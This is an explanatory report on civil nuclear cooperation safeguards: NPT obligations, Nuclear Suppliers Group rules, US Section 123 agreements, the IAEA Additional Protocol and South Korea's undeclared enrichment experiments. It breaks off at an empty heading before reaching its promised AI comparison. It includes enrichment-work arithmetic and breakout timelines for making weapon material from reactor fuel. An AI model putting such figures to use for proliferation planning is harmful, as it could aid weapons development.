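# Safeguards conditions for civil nuclear cooperation, and what they suggest for sharing advanced AI

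## What must a state accept before it can buy a nuclear reactor?

Civil nuclear cooperation is international trade in reactors, reactor fuel and the knowledge needed to run them, for electricity, medicine and research. Some of the same equipment and material can be used in a weapons programme, so the states that sell them attach conditions. The buyer promises not to make bombs. It lets inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, check its nuclear material, and it often gives the seller a say over what happens to the fuel. A few buyers have also renounced enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that yield bomb material. Governments considering sharing advanced AI face a similar problem, and the nuclear conditions are the obvious precedent to examine.

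### Two processes with two uses

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. About 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope (variant of an element) that splits readily and releases energy. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapon-grade uranium has about 90%. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, today mostly in centrifuges that spin uranium gas at high speed. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material if its operators feed the product back through the centrifuges or connect them differently to reach a higher share.

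A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and chemically separates the plutonium in it. The plutonium forms inside the reactor, when some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. Ordinary used fuel contains about 1 kg of plutonium in every 100 kg, according to the safeguards specialist John Carlson (2024) in *HALEU*. While the plutonium remains in the used fuel, intense radiation makes it hard to handle. After separation, an electricity company can recycle it as fuel, or a weapons laboratory can shape it into a bomb core. The IAEA estimates that a state would need one to three months to turn plutonium in used fuel into finished metal weapon parts, one to three weeks if it started from pure plutonium compounds, and seven to ten days if it started from plutonium metal. These estimates assume that the state has already built its conversion plants and tested the rest of the weapon.

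The IAEA's 1968 safeguards document, which appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), already described peaceful nuclear technology as "closely coupled" with the production of weapon material.

### How far reactor fuel is from bomb material

The effort of enrichment has a standard measure, the separative work unit, and the arithmetic is worth doing once because the result is not intuitive. An enrichment plant splits a feed of uranium into a product, richer in uranium-235, and a leftover stream, the tails, which is poorer. Write F, P and W for the masses of feed, product and tails, and f, p and w for the share of uranium-235 in each. Nothing disappears in the plant, so

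F = P + W  and  F × f = P × p + W × w.

MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a handout for a course on nuclear economics, gives the work S as

S = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f),  where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)).

For many enrichment technologies, S is proportional to the energy and capital required. Suppose the product is 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, the feed is natural uranium at 0.711%, and the tails are at 0.3%. The two balance equations give 218 kg of feed and 217 kg of tails. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so S is about 193 units.

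Now let the plant do the job in steps, with each later step returning its leftovers at the natural 0.711% so that the operators can feed them in again. The total does not change, and it divides up like this:

| Level reached | Uranium needed at that level, per kg of final product | Work done so far | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (reactor fuel) | 20.8 kg | 150 units | 78% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 177 units | 92% |
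| 90% (weapon-grade) | 1 kg | 193 units | 100% |

Most enrichment work goes into the first few percentage points, because most of the unwanted uranium-238 is removed at that stage. A state with a stock of ordinary reactor fuel therefore starts with more than three quarters of the enrichment work for a bomb already done. Carlson puts the remaining work at only 16%, assuming that a state in a hurry would discard leftover uranium still containing 2% uranium-235, which uses more uranium but takes less work.

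The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more), 25 kg of uranium-235. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading the figure as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often on a budget that is already short, so the choice of figure is political as well as technical.

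An enrichment plant just large enough to fuel one reactor of about 1,000 megawatts could instead produce some 27 significant quantities of 90% enriched uranium a year. The reactor loads roughly 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year, and at 5% enrichment each kilogram takes 7.2 units of enrichment work, or about 144,000 units in total. Carlson calculates that one significant quantity, 27.8 kg at 90% enrichment, takes 5,370 units to make from natural uranium. A plant sized for 4% fuel could make about 20 significant quantities a year. If the 5% plant started with 815 kg of its finished fuel material, it would need only 835 units for one significant quantity, a little over two days of its capacity, though in practice the operators would first have to rearrange the machines. Twenty tonnes of used fuel also hold around 200 kg of plutonium, or 25 significant quantities.

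A state can run a reactor without an enrichment or reprocessing plant if it buys fuel abroad and leaves the used fuel intact. Suppliers worry much less about the reactor than about the buyer building one of these plants. The commercial case for building one is often weak. Carlson estimates that recovering plutonium from ordinary used fuel effectively costs $280,000 per kilogram and calls reprocessing "totally uneconomic today"; Japan is the only state without nuclear weapons that has a commercial reprocessing plant. Fuel enriched to between 5% and 20%, which several new reactor designs would use, might strengthen the commercial case. It would also leave a would-be bomb-maker much less enrichment to do, at 345 units of work per significant quantity.

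### The treaty bargain

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) separates the five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) from all other members, which promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Articles III and IV are the clauses that matter for trade (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

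Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. It also bars every party from supplying such a state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process, use or produce fissionable material, unless the material involved comes under safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination, and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

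The treaty mentions neither enrichment nor reprocessing. A government that wants its own centrifuges can claim them as peaceful technology under Article IV, and nothing in the text plainly contradicts it. A supplier that would rather not sell centrifuges can answer that a right to develop a technology is not a right to receive it from any particular seller. Most later disputes over supply conditions stem from this omission. Article X intensifies them because it lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A state could lawfully build an enrichment plant under inspection, then leave the treaty and keep the plant.

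A comprehensive safeguards agreement puts Article III into practice. The state reports its nuclear material to the IAEA, keeps accounts of what comes in and goes out, and provides design information about its plants. Inspectors check the accounts against their own measurements and use seals and cameras to track material between visits. The aim is only to verify that the state has not diverted material to nuclear explosives. In principle the agreement covers everything in the country, but in practice the IAEA has access only to the facilities and activities that the government has declared, according to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026).

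States with little or no nuclear material can have a lighter version of the safeguards agreement, through a small quantities protocol. The original text, from 1974, suspends most of the agreement, so the state does not have to give the IAEA an opening inventory or admit inspectors. *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains that the IAEA therefore cannot check whether the state qualifies for the exemption. The IAEA's board recognised this weakness in 2005 and approved a revised text that restores both requirements. The revised protocol is also closed to any state that has decided to build a nuclear facility, whereas a state with the original text can keep its exemption until nuclear material enters the plant. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and could draw a conclusion about 175 of them. The other 15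 all still had protocols based on the 1974 text.

### The suppliers' rule of 1992

Article III let a supplier sell a reactor to a state outside the NPT as long as safeguards covered that reactor and its fuel, even if the rest of the state's nuclear programme went uninspected. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which the main exporters formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, closed most of this loophole in 1992. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013) reproduces the group's guidelines as of that year. Under them, suppliers should transfer listed nuclear items to a state without nuclear weapons only when a safeguards agreement in force there covers all its present and future peaceful activities.

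The guidelines exempt contracts from before 3 April 1992 and allow exceptional sales that are essential for the safe operation of an existing plant. If the buyer's comprehensive agreement ends, the buyer must conclude another that at least covers the supplied items. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, the supplier and buyer should arrange their own verification. A buyer that refuses this arrangement should let the supplier take the goods back. These provisions are guidance, which each government applies through its own export law. The members also reserved the right to add stricter national conditions, as the United States had done long before.

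### What American law adds

Under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, American companies cannot export reactors, major reactor parts or reactor fuel until Washington has concluded a cooperation agreement with the buyer's government. Diplomats call it a 123 agreement. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, lists nine requirements for an agreement with a state that has no nuclear weapons:

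1. Safeguards stay on everything supplied, and on the nuclear material made with it, for as long as the partner holds it, even if the agreement itself ends.
2. The partner keeps IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities.
3. The partner uses nothing supplied, and nothing made with it, for nuclear explosives, for research on them or for any other military purpose.
4. The United States may demand its material and equipment back, along with the fissile material they produced, if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards agreement.
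5. The partner passes no supplied material, facilities or restricted data to anyone else without US consent.
6. The partner keeps the material physically secure.
7. The partner does not enrich or reprocess supplied material, or material that has been used in or produced by supplied facilities, without prior US approval.
8. The partner stores plutonium, uranium-233 and highly enriched uranium from the cooperation only where the United States has approved in advance.
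9. If the partner builds a plant or makes material with sensitive technology from the United States, chiefly know-how for enrichment and reprocessing, all these requirements apply to the result.

The State Department negotiates the agreement, with the Department of Energy's concurrence, and writes a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, which assesses whether the text meets the nine requirements and whether the controls are adequate. A classified annex summarises the intelligence. The President must then determine in writing that the agreement will promote the common defence and security and will not unreasonably endanger it.

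Congress has 90 days to review the agreement, with 30 for consultation with the foreign affairs committees of both houses, then 60 for hearings and a possible vote. Only days of "continuous session" count, so the clock stops during longer adjournments and restarts from zero when a Congress ends. Since 2019 the law has also barred the President from submitting the assessment for most partners that do not implement an Additional Protocol, which widens the IAEA's access beyond declared sites. The bar lifts 90 days after the President sends Congress a report defending the agreement.

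An agreement that meets all nine requirements takes effect at the end of the review unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. The President can veto the resolution, so opponents in effect need two thirds of both houses. The President may also exempt an agreement from any of the nine requirements, on finding that the requirement would be "seriously prejudicial" to American non-proliferation aims or would otherwise jeopardise defence and security. An exempted agreement takes effect only if Congress votes for it. Kerr and Nikitin report that no agreement in force has used an exemption; for India, which has never joined the NPT, Congress passed a special law in 2006.

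These voting rules encourage negotiators to meet the nine requirements but not exceed them. If an agreement falls short of the nine, the President needs Congress to approve it, and the vote may fail. Members of Congress who want stricter terms need a veto-proof majority.

Even after a 123 agreement is in place, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license each export separately. The law requires exports to stop if the partner tests a nuclear device, materially breaches its safeguards agreement or violates the 123 agreement.

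### The gap that consent rights leave

Of the nine requirements, only comprehensive safeguards apply to the partner's whole nuclear programme, and they require inspection without limiting what the partner may build. The American veto over enrichment and reprocessing is tied to the goods the United States supplies. It is quite strong for plutonium, because it covers any fuel that has been through an American reactor, including fuel from another country. It is weak for enrichment, because the partner can mine its own uranium and enrich it in centrifuges from a different seller without breaching the agreement. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* (2023) likewise notes that a standard agreement does not keep the partner from getting the technology, or the material to use in it, from somewhere else.

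A state that holds a veto can also agree to give it up. In 1988 the United States gave Japan 30 years of advance consent to ship used fuel to Europe for reprocessing, and it later agreed to let India reprocess used fuel at new plants under safeguards.

Suppliers can ask a buyer to accept four conditions, which run roughly from least to most demanding. The first is comprehensive safeguards, which let inspectors follow the material that a state declares. The NPT already requires these of almost every likely buyer. The second is consent rights, which give the seller control over its own goods and their products. Two further conditions address what these leave out. An Additional Protocol helps the IAEA search for what a state has not declared. Under renunciation, the buyer gives up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory, whatever the origin of the equipment or uranium. The United Arab Emirates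 accepted all four conditions in its 2009 agreement with the United States, and American officials later called the combination the "gold standard". Kerr and Nikitin point out that US law does not require a partner to renounce either process.

Renouncing enrichment also makes a breach easier for inspectors to prove, because discovering a centrifuge plant is enough. Where enrichment is lawful, they have to establish that a plant is making only what its operators declare, and the government can argue for years about the particles they find, their measurements and its own intentions.

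## What does the Additional Protocol let inspectors do?

After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme despite its comprehensive safeguards agreement. Soon afterwards, the IAEA discovered that North Korea had also hidden nuclear work. Checking a state's accounts could not reveal material the state had never recorded in them. Even at declared facilities, the rules at the time let inspectors into only certain areas (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2021).

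The IAEA responded with Programme 93+2, which began in 1993 and was meant to take two years. Some of its measures needed no new agreement, such as looking for traces of undeclared work inside facilities that inspectors already visited. Others needed more legal authority, which only states could grant. An IAEA committee negotiated the text of the Additional Protocol in 1996 and 1997, and the IAEA's board adopted it on 15 May 1997 (INFCIRC/540). *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) documents the negotiations at length.

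The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (INFCIRC/540) is a template, and each state concludes its own protocol with the agency. According to the template's foreword, a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has to accept all of the measures. Most states therefore have little room to tailor their protocols, although the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes them as individually tailored. States with nuclear weapons can accept fewer measures. India did so, and the Arms Control Association (2026) notes that critics consider its version weak.

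### What a state has to declare

Ordinary safeguards begin with nuclear material. The Protocol also covers much of what a state needs before it has any, such as mines, laboratories and machine shops. The protocol that 13 members of the European Union signed in 1998, reproduced in the IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (2005), follows the model's numbering and shows how the template looks in use. Article 2 requires a declaration of:

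- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, wherever it takes place, if the state funds, authorises or controls it;
- every building on each nuclear site, with a map, its use and, where that is not obvious, its contents;
- the scale of operations at places that make certain listed equipment, such as centrifuge parts;
- the location, status and capacity of uranium mines and of the plants that concentrate uranium or thorium ore;
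- uranium still too impure for fuel-making or enrichment, at any location with more than 10 tonnes of it, and exports and imports of such uranium for non-nuclear uses above the same amount;
- material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards, and waste containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium on which safeguards have ended;
- exports of listed equipment and non-nuclear materials, with the quantity and destination, and confirmation of imports when the IAEA asks for it;
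- general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

The reporting duty is weaker for private work, because governments do not control everything on their territory. If a company researches enrichment or reprocessing without state money or authorisation, the government must make "every reasonable effort" to report it. The same standard applies when the IAEA asks about a building outside a nuclear site that seems to serve the site.

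Under Article 3, a state must submit most of its first declaration within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, and updates by 15 May each year. It must report exports of listed equipment quarterly.

These declarations are much looser than nuclear accounts. A mine's owner, for example, does not have to account for each kilogram of ore. The declarations are useful mostly because inspectors can compare them with other information. If one state reports shipping centrifuge equipment to another, the IAEA can ask the importer to confirm the delivery, then check whether the importer has declared an activity that would need the equipment. A new building in a satellite photograph should appear on the next site map. The IAEA has a lot of information to compare. In 2025 it bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, collected nearly 1,000 samples and carried out nearly 3,000 verifications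 in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

### Where inspectors may go, and how soon

A visit under the Protocol is called complementary access. Article 4 forbids the IAEA to verify the declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors can't simply work through the list. They need a reason that fits the kind of place they want to see. Articles 4 and 5 together give this scheme:

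| Place | Permitted reason for the visit | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site | To check, selectively, for undeclared material or activities | No substitute allowed |
| Mines, ore plants, and declared locations of impure or exempted material or waste | The same | No substitute allowed |
| Closed-down nuclear facilities | To confirm that they are closed down | No substitute allowed |
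| Declared research, manufacturing and import locations outside nuclear sites | To resolve a question or inconsistency | The state must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
| Any other location the IAEA names | To resolve a question or inconsistency, starting with environmental samples | The state must try to satisfy the IAEA at adjacent locations or by other means |

The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and the activities it plans. When inspectors are already at a site to inspect it or check its design, they can ask to see any other place there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Visits take place in working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. The state may send escorts, as long as they do not delay the inspectors.

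The shorter notice matters most at a large research centre with dozens of buildings, where scientists could do undeclared work a few doors from a laboratory that inspectors visit regularly. Two hours leaves little time to empty a room. With a day's notice, a government could remove equipment, though removing every trace of the work would be much harder.

That is why environmental sampling is so important to the Protocol. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Enrichment and time in a reactor change the proportions of the isotopes, so a single particle can show what kind of process it went through. On a nuclear site, inspectors can also look around, use radiation detectors and apply seals. At a location the state never declared, Article 6 requires inspectors to take samples first. They may look around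 and use detectors only if the samples do not resolve the question.

Article 9 provides for sampling over a wide area, which could in principle help inspectors find a plant whose location nobody outside the country knows. The Arms Control Association counts this among the Protocol's additional tools, but the IAEA may not request such access until its board has approved the technique and the procedures for using it.

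A government may have legitimate reasons to limit what inspectors see. A centrifuge factory, for example, contains trade secrets and designs that would help another country build centrifuges. Under Article 7, the state can ask for managed access, which might mean covering a machine or keeping to an agreed route. The arrangements must still let the IAEA do what it needs to do to give credible assurance that the location holds no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Inspectors and hosts can disagree about whether an arrangement meets that requirement.

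In return, Article 10 requires the IAEA to report its activities to the state within 60 days, its findings on any inconsistency within 30 days of reaching them, and its overall conclusions once a year. Article 11 gives the state three months to object to a newly appointed inspector.

### Two particles in Seoul

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) documents one inconsistency from start to finish. In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles in samples from the hot cells (shielded chambers where technicians handle highly radioactive material) at a research reactor site in Seoul. The particles contained plutonium and depleted uranium (uranium with less than the natural share of uranium-235) that had spent a short time in a reactor. South Korea had declared nothing that would explain them.

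Sampling hot cells was still fairly new, and the IAEA treated the result with caution. It raised the matter with South Korea in December 1999, two years after the discovery, and South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium separation. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and the IAEA asked for an explanation that December. South Korea's Additional Protocol entered into force on 19 February 2004, and on 31 March the government admitted in a letter that scientists had carried out a plutonium separation experiment.

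In 1981, scientists put a small fuel assembly with 2.5 kg of depleted uranium into the reactor for 82 days. They dissolved it in April and May 1982 and tried to extract the plutonium. A South Korean inventory report dated 31 May 1982 still listed the assembly as being in the reactor. A later report wrote it off as an assembly that had never been irradiated.

Inspectors visited in the autumn of 2004, examined the irradiation records and sealed the dismantled equipment and the remaining solution. South Korea said the assembly had contained 0.7 g of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of the IAEA's 8 kg significant quantity. The IAEA's own estimate was of the same order. Its sample analysis confirmed that the experiment could not have taken place after 1982. Some gaps remained, since officials said no operating records of the separation had survived.

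The Protocol was only partly responsible for uncovering the experiment. The IAEA took the samples that exposed it under South Korea's ordinary safeguards agreement, at a facility that the agreement already covered, and asked the decisive question before the Protocol took effect. South Korea's admission came within six weeks of the Protocol's entry into force, which suggests that the coming declaration added pressure, but the second set of samples may have been enough to prompt it. The case does show how long evidence can last, since the particles were still there 15 years after the experiment.

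### What South Korea declared in August 2004

The Protocol made a clearer difference at a Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) laser research centre in Daejeon. The IAEA asked to visit in December 2002 and again in April 2003, but South Korea refused both times, and the IAEA had no right to insist. In March 2004, with the Protocol in force, inspectors were allowed in. South Korea did not let them take environmental samples, saying it had not yet submitted its first declaration. It also still said that its laser enrichment research involved no nuclear material.

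The declaration of 23 August 2004 contradicted that statement. Scientists at Daejeon had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They vaporised uranium metal and tuned the lasers to affect the uranium-235 atoms, so that they could collect those atoms separately. They started with 3.5 kg of natural uranium and produced about 200 mg enriched to an average of 10% and a peak of 77%. The government said that it had learned of the work only in June 2004, and that the head of KAERI alone had authorised it.

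Inspectors arrived a week later, and the story grew as they worked:

- The enrichment runs belonged to a series of at least ten related experiments between 1993 and 2000.
- The uranium metal came from undeclared work in the 1980s, in which two laboratories had made about 154 kg of it. South Korea's August declaration left out some of this work, which emerged only through the inspections.
- An IAEA question based on published information brought out another experiment, from 1979 to 1981, which had tried to enrich uranium chemically. It hardly worked, raising the uranium-235 content to 0.72%.

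The IAEA could not confirm how much uranium metal South Korea had made, because KAERI had dismantled the laboratories in 1994. Samples that supposedly came from a Korean mine also contained depleted uranium, which does not occur naturally.

This work did not bring South Korea close to a bomb. The enriched product contained about 20 mg of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity. The IAEA's director general still called the failure to report the work "a matter of serious concern", because the work involved both enrichment and plutonium separation. The IAEA (2004) announced that its board shared this view and had concluded its discussion of the case on 26 November.

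The findings surprised people who followed South Korea. Most analysts had assumed that the country gained too much from its clean record to risk it, according to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures*. In 1992 both Koreas had also promised not to acquire plutonium or enrichment facilities. The laser experiments came eight years later. The promise evidently did not stop the head of a state institute from approving them, although it is debatable whether a laboratory bench counts as a "facility".

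South Korea's ordinary safeguards agreement already required it to report the uranium, but for years it had not done so. The Protocol added a deadline for a fuller account of its nuclear research, and a right of access that made it harder for South Korea to refuse inspectors as it had before. This worked with a government that, once it had decided to disclose, gave inspectors access to scientists, buildings and samples. The case is weaker evidence that the Protocol would work against a government determined to conceal a programme, which could submit a false declaration and hope that nothing contradicted it.

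### What the IAEA concludes each year

The IAEA reports its findings in an annual Safeguards Statement. If a state has only a comprehensive agreement, the most the IAEA can conclude is that the state's *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has an Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that *all* of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To do so, the IAEA must find no sign that the state diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

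JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, sets out how the results for 2024 divide:

| Agreements in force | Number of states | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| | 61 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities; evaluation of the rest continues |
| | 1 | None |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
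| | 14 | None |
| Agreements for particular items (states outside the NPT) | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary agreements (the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT) | 5 | Material under safeguards at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as the agreements allow |

The newer figures are almost the same. In a 2026 statement to the IAEA's board, the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) reported that 75 states had the broader conclusion and 63 were still under evaluation.

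So nearly half of the states that have accepted the Protocol are still waiting for its main result, and the wait can last more than a decade. Morocco's protocol entered into force in April 2011, and the IAEA first drew the broader conclusion for Morocco in its statement for 2024. The United Arab Emirates brought its protocol into force in December 2010. Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, reports that the country's conclusion for 2025 was its fourth in a row, so the run began with the conclusion for 2022. A supplier that asks a buyer to ratify the Protocol should not expect the IAEA to have drawn the broader conclusion by the time the supplier ships the reactor fuel.

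States have a practical reason to want the broader conclusion, because it lets the IAEA combine its ordinary and additional measures into "integrated safeguards", usually with fewer routine inspections. According to JAEA, 71 of the 75 states are under this arrangement.

The broader conclusion, which the IAEA renews every year, is a judgement that inspectors have found no sign of hidden nuclear work, though they can't prove that none exists.

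### What inspectors still cannot do

The Protocol limits when and where inspectors can go, though people sometimes describe it as "anytime, anywhere" inspection. Outside nuclear sites and the other places in the first three rows of the access table, the IAEA needs a specific question or inconsistency to request access. It normally has to let the state explain first, unless delay would defeat the purpose of the visit, and it must say what it suspects in its written notice. These rules protect honest states from speculative searches, but they also give dishonest states advance warning.

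The Protocol is weakest on weapon design. Article 2 covers research on the fuel cycle, which means making, using and reprocessing nuclear material. A team that models a warhead on computers or tests the conventional explosives around a dummy core may never handle uranium or plutonium, so the state need not declare its work. If the IAEA learns of the team's building another way, it can ask to take samples there, but they may well contain no trace of nuclear material. If the question remains open, inspectors can then look around the building, but by that time the team could have moved its computers.

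A government can also refuse access. For most places outside nuclear sites, the Protocol lets a state say it is unable to give access, as long as it tries to satisfy the IAEA in some other way. South Korea's refusal to allow samples in March 2004 shows that even a state with a protocol in force can find grounds to delay inspectors for some months. The IAEA cannot force entry. It can report the refusal to its board, but enforcement is up to the states, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out.

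If a state refuses access it has agreed to give, other governments can at least see that it is not meeting its duty. South Korea had not yet accepted any such duty when it turned inspectors away in 2002 and 2003.

### Who has joined and who has not

By September 2026, 160 states had signed an Additional Protocol and 146 had one in force, according to Kerr and Nikitin, who draw on the IAEA's list of 30 June. About 60 states had a protocol in operation at the end of 2004 and 138 at the end of 2021, but growth has since slowed to about one or two states a year. The latest additions are Saint Vincent and the Grenadines in 2025 and Guinea and Somalia in 2026, none of which has a nuclear power plant.

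Relatively few states still lack an Additional Protocol, but they include some important ones. Argentina and Brazil both run nuclear power plants and have enrichment technology, and neither has signed. They are the only states with an American 123 agreement in force that lack a protocol, though they check each other's nuclear material through a joint accounting system. Egypt, Syria and Venezuela were not listed in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* at the end of 2024, and in 2026 the European External Action Service was still urging Syria to conclude one. Saudi Arabia has refused the Protocol and agreed with the United States on a narrower substitute. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea have no protocol either.

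Other states have signed an Additional Protocol but not ratified it. At the end of 2024 they included Algeria, Belarus, Iran, Malaysia, Myanmar and Tunisia. Iran applied its protocol provisionally from January 2016 until February 2021.

Brazil objects on principle to making a voluntary measure the standard for IAEA safeguards, according to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace. South Africa, which has had a protocol in force since 2002, wants every state to join but agrees that joining is voluntary. A draft final document for an NPT review conference similarly described joining as a "sovereign decision" that becomes a legal obligation once the protocol is in force. The NPT therefore gives the IAEA no way to make a reluctant state sign. Suppliers have more leverage. Some states have ratified the protocol to meet other states' conditions for nuclear cooperation, according to the Center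 for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

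## Which suppliers require the Additional Protocol?

Neither the NPT nor the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines on reactors and fuel require a buyer to have an Additional Protocol. Since 2011 the guidelines have called for one before a supplier exports enrichment or reprocessing technology, although they allow a substitute that accommodates Argentina and Brazil. Individual governments can set stricter conditions. Australia refuses to sell uranium to a state without a protocol. American law allows an agreement with such a state but makes it slower to conclude.

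### Why the suppliers have not agreed on a general rule

The NSG added comprehensive safeguards to its guidelines in 1992, but it did not add the Protocol soon after the IAEA adopted the model text in 1997. When its members met in Paris in 2000, they only encouraged states to conclude a protocol. In February 2004, President George W. Bush proposed that from 2005 suppliers should sell equipment for civil nuclear programmes only to states that had signed a protocol. A week earlier, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan had admitted passing nuclear technology to other countries.

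The members did not adopt the proposal. According to a commentary from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy (2021), they acknowledged in 2005 that they were discussing such a condition, and in 2006 they agreed on how to continue the discussion. Fifteen years later they still had no consensus.

Before the 2005 NPT review conference, a Brazilian official told American diplomats that Brazil opposed making the Additional Protocol a condition for ordinary nuclear exports. According to the US cable about the meeting, republished by the New Zealand news site Scoop, Brazil's congress also wanted to see a "concerted effort towards nuclear disarmament" before it would consider approving a protocol.

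All 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group have to agree to a change in its guidelines, and requiring the Additional Protocol would have hurt several of them. In 2021 Argentina had three power reactors, Brazil had two, and Belarus had one running and another under construction. None of the three countries had a protocol in force. A rule with immediate effect would have stopped them importing fuel and parts for reactors already supplying electricity. Other members could have lost sales. China was selling reactors to Pakistan, and Russia was selling them to Belarus. In 2022 Russia also began building reactors in Egypt, which has no protocol.

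Some members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group also object on legal grounds. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mostly developing countries, argues that making the Protocol a condition of supply contravenes Article IV of the NPT, which recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy. South Africa and Belarus belong to both groups. South Africa has an Additional Protocol, but by 2009 it was the main objector to requiring one even for enrichment and reprocessing technology (Pretorius, 2013).

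The Center on Global Energy Policy suggests three ways to soften a general rule:

- **Accept a substitute.** The group could reuse its 2011 wording, which would in effect require a protocol from every state without nuclear weapons except Argentina and Brazil. Critics of that wording say it treats the two countries' joint inspections as equal to the Protocol, and that other states could set up regional systems of their own to avoid it. Hibbs (2010), in *Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA Additional Protocol*, had already warned that exempting the pair would undermine efforts to establish the Protocol.
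- **Exempt existing contracts.** This would protect current sales, but members would have to agree on which contracts count. They have argued about this before. When China joined the group in 2004, it reportedly declared that two reactors for Pakistan's Chashma site predated its membership and so escaped the 1992 rule. In 2010 it made the same argument for two more.
- **Set a later starting date.** Governments would have several years to ratify a protocol before the rule affected trade.

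A later date would probably help with Belarus, which has signed a protocol and only needs to bring it into force. It would do less to persuade Brazil, which objects to the condition itself.

The rule would affect few existing customers. In June 2021, 57 UN members had no Additional Protocol in force, but only five had power reactors running, under construction or planned: Argentina, Belarus, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan. The rule would matter more for newcomers, which still need a supplier.

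### What individual suppliers require

Australia has the clearest rule. The Australian Safeguards and Non-proliferation Office's *Australia's Uranium Export policy* makes an Additional Protocol "a pre-condition for the supply of Australian obligated uranium to all states", including those with nuclear weapons. The buyer must also accept IAEA safeguards, and fallback safeguards if those lapse. The buyer needs Australia's consent to reprocess the material, transfer it or enrich it beyond 20%. Officials account for the uranium as it moves through the fuel cycle.

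Australia easily met its own standard. In 1997 it became the first country to bring an Additional Protocol into force, according to *25th Anniversary of key nuclear non-proliferation agreement*, a statement from its foreign ministry, DFAT. But its leverage is limited because it exports uranium and no reactors, and a customer that dislikes its terms can buy uranium from another country.

For most other suppliers, sales and diplomatic statements are better evidence than any published rule. Russia's nuclear sales to Belarus and Egypt and China's to Pakistan show that neither country requires the Protocol of every buyer. Canada has not always required it either. A Canadian company helped refurbish Argentina's Embalse reactor, which returned to service in 2019.

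France, Japan and South Korea all urge every state to join the Protocol in diplomatic meetings, but this is a weaker policy than refusing to sell to states that have not joined. Saudi Arabia, which has rejected the Protocol, invited French, South Korean, Russian and Chinese companies to bid for its first two power reactors, according to the Arms Control Association. The invitation suggests that Saudi Arabia thought France or South Korea might approve a sale without the Protocol, though it does not prove that either would have.

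### Section 1264 in the United States

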